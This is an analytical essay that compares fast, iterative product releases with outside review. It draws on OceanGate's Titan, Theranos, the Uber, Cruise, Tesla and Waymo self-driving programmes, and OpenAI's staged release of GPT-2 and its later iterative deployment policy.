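That winter, more than 20 submersible specialists signed a letter warning Rush that his "experimental" approach could lead to results ranging "from minor to catastrophic". The professional society many of them belonged to never formally sent it, but Rush received a copy and discussed it with one of the people behind it.

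In April 2019 Rush took three other people down to 3,760 metres off the Bahamas. One of them, who owned a submersible, heard cracks as sharp as gunshots and wrote to Rush that part of the hull seemed to be breaking down. He asked how many more dives Rush planned and what would make him stop. In the reply quoted by the U.S. Coast Guard, Rush said he wanted up to five more, partly to gather acoustic data, and gave no condition for stopping.

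On 29 May 2019 a pilot shone a light behind the hull's inner lining and found a crack, which turned out to be about four feet long. OceanGate's director of engineering refused to approve that summer's Titanic trip, and Rush fired him in July. OceanGate blamed the trip's cancellation on the loss of its support ship and did not tell customers about the crack. It later scrapped the hull.

Four people had been to 3,760 metres in the hull before the dives exposed it as bad. Nobody was hurt, so a founder could call this a success for learning by use. But Rush drew only a narrow lesson from the failure, replacing the hull without bringing in anyone from outside to check the next one.

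### Rush's case against regulation

OceanGate defended its position in a 2019 blog post, arguing that classing could not ensure safety by itself because inspectors came once a year at best and did not check whether the operator followed its procedures on each dive. This is true, as the permit system on Piper Alpha showed, but it is a reason to add checks on operations, not to drop the check on the hull.

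Rush also believed that classification societies held back innovation. He had no recognised standard to follow for a carbon-fibre submersible hull, but the NTSB notes that classification societies have a procedure for new technology. One of them classed Limiting Factor, a two-person submersible that can reach 11,000 metres.

He had a better complaint about the Coast Guard, whose policy limited certified passenger submersibles to about 45 metres because rescue divers cannot go much deeper. An operator who wanted to take tourists to the Titanic had no realistic way to get American certification.

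Rush avoided the rules instead of trying to change them. He called his customers "mission specialists", though some paid $250,000 for a dive. He did not register Titan in any country, and he took it to the Titanic wreck in international waters. An employee who was also a Coast Guard reservist warned him that the plan was illegal, and later testified that Rush had talked of buying a congressman if the Coast Guard became a problem.

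### The bang on dive 80

The second hull had as many warning signs as the first. A new analysis predicted that it would hold to about 7,500 metres, but in 2020 a scale model imploded at 2,800 metres, and engineers stopped the test of another at 2,500 because it was about to fail. OceanGate blamed wrinkles in the carbon fibre and switched to building the hull from five layers, each about an inch thick, glued together. It did not make a new scale model to test this process.

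The Titan's finished hull survived a test at the pressure found 4,200 metres down, about 9% deeper than the Titanic wreck. OceanGate had originally wanted a hull that would fail only at 2.25 times its working depth. It also never tested how many dives the hull could survive.

Rush relied on sensors to warn him. Some detected the sound of breaking fibres, and others measured how much the hull deformed under load. If the system counted 30 loud events in a dive, the pilot's screen turned yellow. At 50 it turned red, and the pilot was supposed to abort. OceanGate had based these thresholds on earlier hulls and models made differently. The count reset to zero after each dive.

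On 15 July 2022, Titan was returning from the hull's eleventh trip to the wreck when people on board and in a boat on the surface heard a loud bang. The sensors recorded a burst of noise and a sudden jump in strain. OceanGate's latest director of engineering noticed the change and told Rush. Rush concluded that the hull had shifted in its frame and, according to the NTSB, said, "Let's dive again and see what happens." Titan made three more dives that month, two of which reached the wreck.

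OceanGate had plotted the strain against time, which made dives hard to compare because the load on a hull depends on its depth and no two dives follow the same timetable. The NTSB later plotted the same measurements against depth. On dives before the bang, strain rose in a straight line as Titan went down. On every later dive, the line curved at depths of less than about 500 metres.

The NTSB concluded that layers of the hull had probably separated. Separated layers respond differently to light pressure, but at greater depth the water squeezes them together and they behave much like a sound hull again, so two more successful trips to the wreck were poor evidence that Titan was safe. OceanGate already had enough data to discover the damage but lacked someone who knew how to read it.

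Three of the eight acoustic sensors were also not working, according to the U.S. Coast Guard. A contractor raised safety concerns, including what passengers had said about the bang. A director told her she lacked an explorer's attitude, and the company sent her home early.

OceanGate left Titan outdoors through much of the Newfoundland winter, where water inside the hull could have frozen and widened the damage. In 2023 it towed the craft thousands of miles through rough seas with the sensors off. On 18 June, on Titan's first deep dive of the year, the hull imploded at about 3,350 metres, killing Rush and the four people he was taking to the wreck.

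The hull had reached the wreck 13 times by then. If every dive had carried the same risk, 13 successes would still have been consistent with a failure rate of about one in five, since 0.8¹³ is about 5%. The record was even weaker evidence of safety because each dive could add to the damage. OceanGate made the record look longer by including the first hull's 49 dives in Titan's total.

### Theranos and the gap in oversight

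Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and promised it could run hundreds of tests on a drop of blood from a fingertip. An appeals judge later called this promise a "mirage" (CBS News, *Appeals court upholds convictions of Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes*).

In the United States, a company normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a testing device to other laboratories. But for decades, the FDA had chosen not to enforce most of its rules on laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and uses itself. Theranos kept its device in its own laboratory, so it could offer most of its tests without showing the FDA that they worked. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) inspected laboratories but mainly checked how they operated, and its inspectors might arrive long after patients had begun using a test.

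Theranos began offering blood tests to the public at a Walgreens pharmacy in California in September 2013, and later expanded to about 40 Walgreens stores in Arizona. In October 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company ran most of its tests on ordinary machines bought from other manufacturers, and that some employees doubted the accuracy of its own device.

CMS inspectors visited the Theranos laboratory in California on 20 November 2015. They found that Theranos kept running tests when its quality checks gave erratic results. In January the agency wrote that the laboratory's practices posed "immediate jeopardy to patient safety" and gave it ten days to respond (Fortune, 2016). Fortune (2016) reported in March that, over six months, 81 patients had received blood results without adequate quality control.

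The most dangerous problem involved haematology, the study of blood, and included a test of how quickly blood clots (Dark Daily, 2016). Doctors use that test to set doses of the blood thinner warfarin, so a wrong result could lead them to prescribe too much, which can cause bleeding, or too little, which can allow a clot to form.

Theranos replied, in a statement carried by KQED, that the most serious finding concerned only one area of the laboratory and that it was already correcting the faults. CMS did not accept the company's evidence, and on 18 March it wrote to Holmes and her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, proposing sanctions (*Proposed Sanctions*, 2016). That May the Wall Street Journal reported that Theranos had voided two years of results from its own device and corrected many thousands of other results. CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate in July, and the company closed in 2018.

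The FDA issued a rule in 2024 to bring laboratory-developed tests under its ordinary requirements, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025. The regulatory gap Theranos used is therefore still largely open.

### Fraud and haste

In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients. That July another jury convicted Balwani of defrauding both groups. Holmes received 135 months in prison and Balwani 155, and both began their sentences in 2023. In *USA v. Holmes* (2025), the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court upheld the convictions, the sentences and an order to repay $452 million. It upheld them again that December in its *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025), and the case went to the Supreme Court in May 2026.

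Holmes was punished for lying about what Theranos had achieved. Whether she offered the tests too early is a separate question. A hasty but honest founder might have told patients that the device was experimental and asked them to repeat every test elsewhere. Kingshuk Das, a former Theranos laboratory director, testified that the device was "unsuitable for clinical use" (Courthouse News), and it would have been just as unsuitable if Holmes had believed in it.

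Rush probably believed in Titan, since he piloted it himself and died in it, but he also misled people. OceanGate hid the crack in its first hull, and the U.S. Coast Guard accuses him of misrepresenting Titan as almost indestructible. The threat of prison may deter a founder who knows the product does not work, but it does little to restrain one who has persuaded himself that it does. Rush is therefore the more useful warning for an industry whose leaders sincerely believe in what they are building.

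### The five conditions

Neither company met the conditions for safe iteration, but the two failed in different ways.

| Condition | Titan | Theranos's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are visible | Partly met. The sensors recorded the damage, but OceanGate misread the data | Not met. A wrong result looks like a right one unless somebody repeats the test |
| Failures are small | Not met. A collapse kills everyone on board | Not met for results that decide treatment, such as clotting times |
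| Failures appear quickly | Not met. Eleven months passed between the bang and the implosion | Often not met. A missed illness may take years to show |
| Failures are reversible | Not met | Partly met. Theranos could void a result but could not undo treatment based on it |
| The people at risk accepted it | Partly met. Passengers knew that Titan was experimental, but OceanGate exaggerated its safety record | Not met. Patients thought they were buying an ordinary blood test |

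Both companies could have learned by trial and error without putting their customers at risk. In June 2018 OceanGate lowered the empty first hull to 4,000 metres on a line. It could have lowered the second hull the same way repeatedly until it broke, which would have taught the engineers how many dives the design could survive, much as SpaceX learned from losing uncrewed rockets. Theranos could have taken a second, ordinary blood sample from each volunteer and compared the results before any doctor relied on the new device.

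An AI lab can also collect warnings and misread them. Its managers, like Rush, may decide for themselves which measurements matter and how bad a result must be before they stop. A lab is better protected if it commits to those criteria before testing and lets outsiders see the data, as Europe's code of practice partly requires. The comparison is imperfect because Titan's engineers could use well-established methods to study a damaged hull, while nobody has an equally reliable way to tell whether a model is dangerous.

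### What two failures can prove

Writers retell the OceanGate and Theranos stories because people died or went to prison. They rarely write books about founders who skipped an outside check and got away with it. Suppose that 100 founders avoid outside review and two of them cause a disaster, while 1,000 accept it and 20 do. The rate is 2% in both groups, but someone who looked only at the two disasters in the first group might conclude that avoiding review was the cause. To measure the danger of avoiding review, a researcher would also have to count the founders in each group who caused no disaster.

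The available comparisons with other operators and laboratories are crude. The nine other submersibles that could reach the Titanic all had outside review, and the U.S. Coast Guard credits the industry's established practices with a strong safety record. But the NTSB counted only active craft, so its count would leave out any reviewed submersible that had been lost. For Theranos, figures in Business Insider's *A very damning letter* show that only 95 of more than 17,000 laboratories had deficiencies in haematology. Theranos's problem was therefore unusual, but this doesn't show that haste caused it, because nobody has reported how many of the 95 were also rushing.

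The investigations add a different kind of evidence by tracing how each failure happened. A reviewer who asked for a test of the new gluing process or a graph of strain against depth would have had a good chance of finding Titan's weakness. This supports outside checks on products like Titan, but it doesn't show how often founders who avoid them will cause harm. Outside approval also doesn't guarantee safety, as the Nimrod's safety case showed.

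Stories of disaster also leave out the harm that regulation can cause. If a rule delays a good medical test, the patients the test would have helped do not know what they missed, and no inquiry counts them. In February 2020, American laboratories needed emergency authorisation from the FDA to use their own COVID-19 tests, even though the government's test was faulty and few others were available. The FDA relaxed the requirement at the end of the month. The freedom that Theranos abused also lets hospital laboratories respond quickly to new diseases.

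Strict rules can even push people out of the system meant to protect them. In 1993, Congress extended the inspection rules to submersibles carrying even one paying passenger. Tourist craft fell from 37% of the submersibles built between 1960 and 1993 to 18% of those built from 1994 to 2017, while small craft that fit none of the usual categories rose from almost nothing to 68%. According to the NTSB, an industry representative told investigators that manufacturers had learned to "find an exception". Rush did the same with his mission specialists.

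Jason Neubauer, who chaired the Coast Guard's investigation, wants stronger oversight and clear options for people whose ideas do not fit the existing rules (*Coast Guard Investigation Reveals OceanGate Titan Tragedy Was Entirely "Preventable"* (2025)). For a craft like Titan, that could mean a legal way to take passengers to the Titanic, on the condition that the craft first made repeated dives without them. This would have been slower and more expensive than what Rush did, but it would have removed his best argument for avoiding the regulators.

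## Fast and slow routes to self-driving cars

Self-driving cars offer a better comparison of fast and slow development than OceanGate's Titan, because no rival used a more careful method to build a carbon-fibre submersible. Uber, Cruise, Tesla and Waymo all put software in control of cars on public roads, but they expanded its use at different speeds and with different safeguards.

### Uber and the death of Elaine Herzberg

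On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars a few months earlier. The operator behind the wheel, who was there to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle. It discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it could not work out that she was walking into the car's path. It also did not treat people away from a crosswalk as likely to cross the road. It predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

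Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. By the end of the second, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg within Uber's braking limits. Uber had designed it to slow down gradually in that situation instead of braking hard to reduce the impact, and it hit her at 39 mph.

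The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's path. With Volvo's braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed its sensors worked perfectly, but the result is still unusually direct evidence about the effect of switching off the braking.

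Uber put two people in each test car until autumn 2017, when it cut the number to one so that it could run more cars. The crash happened less than five months later. Companies such as Cruise kept two people in each car (Fortune, 2019). Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018.

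The NTSB calls this problem automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. All those uneventful trips gave her less reason to watch the road, which weakened the safeguard Uber relied on.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. The division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. A list of hazards would probably have included people crossing away from crosswalks, since operators routinely met them and Uber used dummies to simulate them in training. Arizona had no process for approving self-driving tests, and its governor suspended Uber's testing only after Herzberg's death.

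When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car, left Volvo's braking on and removed the one-second delay. It had solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of its own radars. The cars kept to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. In Uber's simulation, the updated software would have braked early enough to avoid Herzberg. Uber could have made most of these changes before anyone died, even if a founder could call them successful iteration.

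### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) bought in 2016, began offering driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and charging for them the following June. It soon had permits for Phoenix and plans for several other cities. On 10 August 2023 California's utilities commission voted 3 to 1 to let both Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

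WardsAuto reported that the city's fire department and transport agency opposed the expansion. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for car safety, was already investigating reports that Cruise's cars braked too hard or stopped in the road. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, praised California for choosing progress over "our tragic status quo". Human drivers kill many people, which is the best argument for moving quickly.

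Within days, one Cruise car got stuck in wet concrete and another collided with a fire engine, injuring the car's passenger. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told Cruise to halve its fleet. Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023) reported the new limits as 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

On 2 October a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the car pulled over, a manoeuvre meant to reduce danger, and dragged her about 20 feet. The software's model of the situation was wrong in the way Leveson describes. Cruise said this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, so the company could have learned little from its earlier driving about what to do when someone was under the car.

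By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to a law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with the utilities commission. Cruise's staff planned to show officials the full video without explaining it. Poor internet connections disrupted the video in three meetings, and the staff did not mention the dragging. Senior managers were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed Cruise for the first collision. The law firm criticised Cruise's "us versus them" attitude to regulators but found no proof that the company meant to mislead them. However, the firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators.

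Cruise's written report to NHTSA left out that its driverless car had dragged a pedestrian, and the company did not correct the report even after sending the agency the video. Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence the investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. NHTSA had already fined the company $1.5 million.

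The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, and Cruise then grounded its whole fleet. In December 2024 GM (2024) stopped funding the robotaxi service, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. By then GM had invested more than $10 billion, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). The crash may not have been the only reason for the closure, but Cruise had lost more than a year while its competitor kept operating.

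### Tesla's customers as test drivers

Tesla sold its software to ordinary drivers and made them responsible for supervising it. Its Autopilot system, introduced in 2015, steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. In October 2020 Tesla began releasing a more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving, as a beta, unfinished software that users help to test. It went first to a small group of owners, and by late 2022 Tesla offered it to everyone in North America who had paid for it. The rollout was staged, but the drivers supervising the software had much less training than Uber's operators.

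On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. His Tesla went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and injured Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a jury found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and Tesla 33% responsible. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the jury decided that Autopilot's design and rollout had helped make the driver inattentive. Tesla argued that it should not be blamed for a distracted driver. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot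 Crash* (2026), Tesla was expected to appeal.

NHTSA does not approve cars before companies sell them, but it can investigate defects and press for a recall. It opened an investigation into Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars by sending them a software update with more warnings for inattentive drivers. By April 2024 NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot seemed to have played a part. It opened another inquiry because some updated cars had crashed. NHTSA has since investigated how Full Self-Driving handles poor visibility and whether it obeys traffic laws.

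Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car. In July 2026 its head of AI said the fleet had driven more than 380,000 miles without anyone supervising from inside the car and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton (2026), *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Tesla reported passing one million such miles on 3 September (James (2026), *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). By then its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, was carrying passengers in Austin. NHTSA was still evaluating the rollout (Stanciuc (2026), *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*).

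In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a blogger critical of Tesla, studied the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. Motorhead found that crashes had risen faster than miles driven for both Full Self-Driving and the robotaxis. Part of the increase may come from a shift towards city driving, which is harder. The share of Full Self-Driving miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year.

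### Waymo's staged expansion

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020. By early 2023 it had driven one million miles with no one at the wheel and reported two collisions of the kind people would normally report to the police (Waymo (2023)). It then grew much faster, from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By 2026 its cars were driving more than four million miles a week.

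Waymo has also explained how it decides that a car is ready. *A Blueprint for AV Safety*, a 2023 white paper listed in a set of notes on the company's publications called *Waymo Safety Methodology*, describes how Waymo builds a safety case and assesses whether it is credible. Outsiders can criticise the published method, but they would need the finished safety case for a particular city to judge whether Waymo had applied the method well.

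### What the crash figures show

Since 2024 Waymo has published crash data that anyone can download, along with comparisons to human drivers. One study by the company's own staff covers 56.7 million miles, and the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted it after peer review. The study reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers had, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Outsiders can check Waymo's crashes against its reports to NHTSA, but choosing which human drivers to compare them with takes more judgement.

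By March 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, gives both the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, which makes it possible to work out roughly how many crashes lie behind the percentages:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Miles per crash for human drivers |
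|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 48 | 3 | 4.6 million |
| Airbag deployment | 373 | 67 | 590,000 |
| Any reported injury | 862 | 155 | 255,000 |

The 94% reduction in the worst crashes therefore rests on about three crashes. The same software could easily have had one or eight by chance. If the figure for human drivers is right, the true reduction is probably between about 80% and 99%, which is still very large. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the figures include cases where another driver hit its car.

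Minor crashes are more common but harder to compare, because people don't report many of them, while Waymo has to report its own. Waymo adjusts the human figures for this. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. Deaths are harder still to assess. Waymo's fleet had covered 270 million miles by June 2026, just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed.

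By the same arithmetic, any company knows little early on about how safe its cars are. Under the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate of such crashes was no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo had driven 7.1 million miles by the end of October 2023, when it was already allowed to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. It had to justify expanding with other evidence, such as its earlier tests and its safety case.

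Tesla's 380,000 miles were far too few to judge the risk of serious injuries. Human drivers would have had about 1.5 injury crashes over that distance on the roads where Waymo operates. If Tesla's software were as safe as a human driver, it would still have had about a one in five chance of driving that far without an injury crash.

### Waymo's recalls

A good average can also hide faults in particular situations. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo finished sending out a fix on 17 November 2025 and formally recalled the software in December. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo had reported no collisions.

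In June 2026 Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars because they might drive into closed freeway construction zones (Dent (2026), in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). In November the California DMV barred its cars from state freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV said that three had entered restricted construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Days later Waymo filed two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for entering closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on a remedy for that problem (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

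Waymo's safety hub compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, so its excellent results are weak evidence of how safe the cars are on freeways. CrowdStrike and Boeing had also pointed to success under conditions that differed from the ones that mattered. The school bus incidents show another weakness of learning by release, since a company can find a fault and wrongly believe it has fixed it. Waymo's problems came to light without a reported collision partly because the law requires cars to stop for school buses well before a child is in danger. Near misses of that kind are much more useful than crashes, provided that someone records them.

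### Comparing the four companies

| Company | How it widened access | Who could stop it | What it disclosed | Harm that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Tested in five places and cut operators from two to one to run more cars | Arizona, but only after a crash because it had no approval process | A voluntary safety report, eight months after Herzberg's death | One pedestrian killed |
| Cruise | Went from free rides to paid, all-hours service across San Francisco in under two years | California's DMV and utilities commission, through permits | Crash reports, but it left out the dragging | One pedestrian badly hurt |
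| Tesla | Sold unfinished software to drivers, then started robotaxis | NHTSA, by pressing for recalls, and the courts, after harm | Its own safety statistics and the crash reports NHTSA requires | At least 13 fatal crashes linked to misuse of Autopilot by April 2024 |
| Waymo | Expanded city by city after years of testing | California's DMV and utilities commission, and NHTSA through recalls | Downloadable crash data, peer-reviewed studies and its safety case method | About 185 injury crashes by June 2026, where human drivers would have had about 1,025 |

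The last column doesn't rank the companies by safety. Tesla's customers have driven far more miles than the other three fleets combined, so they would have had more fatal crashes even if its software were equally good. They also drive almost anywhere, while Waymo chooses and maps its roads. Tesla relies mainly on cameras, whereas the others also used radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Uber's crash happened in 2018, when every company's software was worse.

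Waymo could spend more than a decade on testing because Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for it. A startup that moved as slowly might have run out of money before carrying a single passenger, leaving no crash record to compare. Waymo's success therefore doesn't show that careful companies usually survive.

Waymo's good results also make it easy to call the company careful in hindsight. It was cautious mostly before 2023. That year it held the same permit as Cruise, and its driverless mileage grew about sevenfold between early in the year and the end of October. Waymo estimated in 2026 that its cars were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days, so if its software had been equally good earlier, expanding faster would have spared some people serious injuries, as Vogt's argument implies.

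Comparing the fast and slow routes is more useful for judging particular decisions than whole companies. Volvo's simulation kept the car, the road and the pedestrian the same and changed only whether the emergency braking was on. Cruise and Waymo worked in the same city under the same regulators, so differences in roads or law can't explain why only Cruise lost its permit in 2023. Cruise hit a pedestrian in circumstances that might have been difficult for any company, but its incomplete account of the crash gave regulators a reason to stop trusting it.

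Herzberg, Benavides, Angulo and the woman in San Francisco were all outside the cars that hit them. A staged rollout limits how many customers a new product can hurt, but a car also endangers everyone it passes, and those people can't read the warnings or decline the ride. Only a public authority can accept or refuse that risk for them. California could do so through its permits, but Arizona had no process for this in 2018.

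## How AI labs adopted iterative deployment

AI labs have mostly decided for themselves how widely to release their models, whereas California officials could decide how many driverless cars Cruise put on the road. OpenAI has publicly explained its release decisions since 2019, and its policy of iterative deployment began with GPT-2, which it at first refused to publish in full.

### GPT-2's staged release

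On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in text. GPT-2 could write a page or more of coherent prose, although it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI was then a nonprofit research laboratory, and many AI researchers expected such laboratories to publish their models for anyone to use. OpenAI instead withheld the full model and published a version less than a tenth of the size. Its *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam.

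OpenAI called its delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model an experiment in "responsible disclosure". In computer security, this means that a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing the details. The comparison was loose, since nobody could fix the public's readiness to believe false text. But OpenAI knew that other laboratories could reproduce GPT-2, and it hoped the delay would give them time to discuss what to publish.

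In May OpenAI settled on a staged release, in which it would publish larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each before publishing the next. Meanwhile, outside research groups examined the unpublished versions. One group, at Cornell University, asked people how credible they found text from versions of different sizes, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

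| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last step doubled the model's size but added only 0.19 to its score, and OpenAI took that as a reason to go ahead. However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for several ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but its staff thought this was too low to rely on the detector alone.

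For example, suppose the detector also wrongly flags 5% of human writing, and a website receives a million human-written posts and 1,000 written by GPT-2. The detector would flag 950 of the GPT-2 posts and 50,000 of the human-written ones, so about 98% of the flagged posts would be human-written.

When OpenAI published the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and admitted that it could not know of every threat. For most of those nine months the public had only the weaker versions, so this finding was weak evidence about how the full model might be misused.

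The attempt to slow other developers had mixed results. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The AI company Hugging Face and researchers at the Allen Institute for AI followed OpenAI's example by holding back their own larger models. But by November, other developers had released models bigger than GPT-2. OpenAI finished its release schedule anyway, to give future developers a complete test case.

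Unlike a web company's staged rollout, GPT-2's staged release allowed no rollback, because anyone could download each version and keep it.

### From a controlled interface to ChatGPT

OpenAI avoided this problem with GPT-3, which it offered from June 2020 through an interface. Customers sent text to the model on OpenAI's computers and received its reply, but never had the model's files. OpenAI said it chose this arrangement because the fees would help pay for its research, few organisations could have run so large a model themselves, and it could restrict access if people found harmful uses. It admitted customers from a waiting list until November 2021. The arrangement gave OpenAI something close to a rollback, as well as records of how people used the model.

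On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" and described it as the latest step in its iterative deployment. Anyone in a supported country could sign up, and a million people did within five days. Iterative deployment means releasing successively stronger models, but it doesn't necessarily limit how many people use each one. ChatGPT was stronger than earlier models, but OpenAI did not try it on a small share of the public first.

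Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that ChatGPT mattered mostly because it set off spending on AI across the industry, brought OpenAI money and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. In his view, these effects had little to do with learning about safety.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the policy more fully in a February 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He argued that what seems right in theory often turns out differently in practice, so OpenAI should keep releasing less powerful systems and adapting as it learned. He said this would reduce the number of situations in which it had only one chance to succeed. Whether it would help with the first critical try depends on how well the lessons transfer, which Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about.

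Altman also wrote that OpenAI would act as if the risks of AGI were existential, meaning they threatened humanity's survival. He said the company would significantly change its plans if the harms of release came to outweigh the benefits. He listed some of the harms, including a more dangerous race between developers, but set no test for deciding when they outweighed the benefits.

### The 2025 statement and Brundage's objection

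In March 2025 OpenAI restated the policy in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden leap. A lab could prepare for such a leap only by rehearsing, which meant treating weak systems such as GPT-2 with "outsized caution". OpenAI now expected gradual progress, with the first AGI as one step in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, a lab makes the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

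Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research and co-written the GPT-2 announcement, accused the company of rewriting history. In posts on X quoted in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he wrote that GPT-2's release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had published it in increments and shared lessons at each step. He added that none of the caution over GPT-2 had rested on expecting a sudden leap.

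The 2019 documents mostly support him. They justify the delay by citing spam, impersonation and misleading news rather than a leap in AI's abilities. OpenAI's later account has some basis, since its staff did see GPT-2 partly as practice for publishing more powerful models, but people who expect gradual progress also have reason to practise.

Brundage also thought the company was judging its caution by hindsight, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. GPT-2 turned out to do little harm, but nobody knew that in February 2019. A precaution can be worthwhile even if the harm never happens, as with home insurance. Mowshowitz quotes the passage about GPT-2 as calling the caution "disproportionate" to the power of the systems, which is harsher than the current wording, "outsized".

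Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof, which safety engineers put on the developer. He thought the statement treated concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that without it the company would "just keep shipping".

A new model can be a large change even when its developer expects gradual progress. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases that differ only slightly. Web engineers release small changes for the same reason. Trager also said that some OpenAI systems might differ greatly from their predecessors. Mowshowitz thinks several of OpenAI's models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, may already have been sudden jumps.

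OpenAI's staff partly conceded this point, writing that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive for future systems". The 2025 statement therefore does not depend on those lessons transferring perfectly, but it does not specify how much transfer is enough to justify a release.

### The three claimed benefits

OpenAI expects iterative deployment to improve its understanding of safety and misuse, give society time to adapt, and let people benefit from AI.

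The argument about misuse resembles Ries's point about rare bugs. A lab can find some of these problems by releasing a model to a limited group, as OpenAI did when it admitted GPT-3 customers gradually, though a smaller group will reveal fewer of them.

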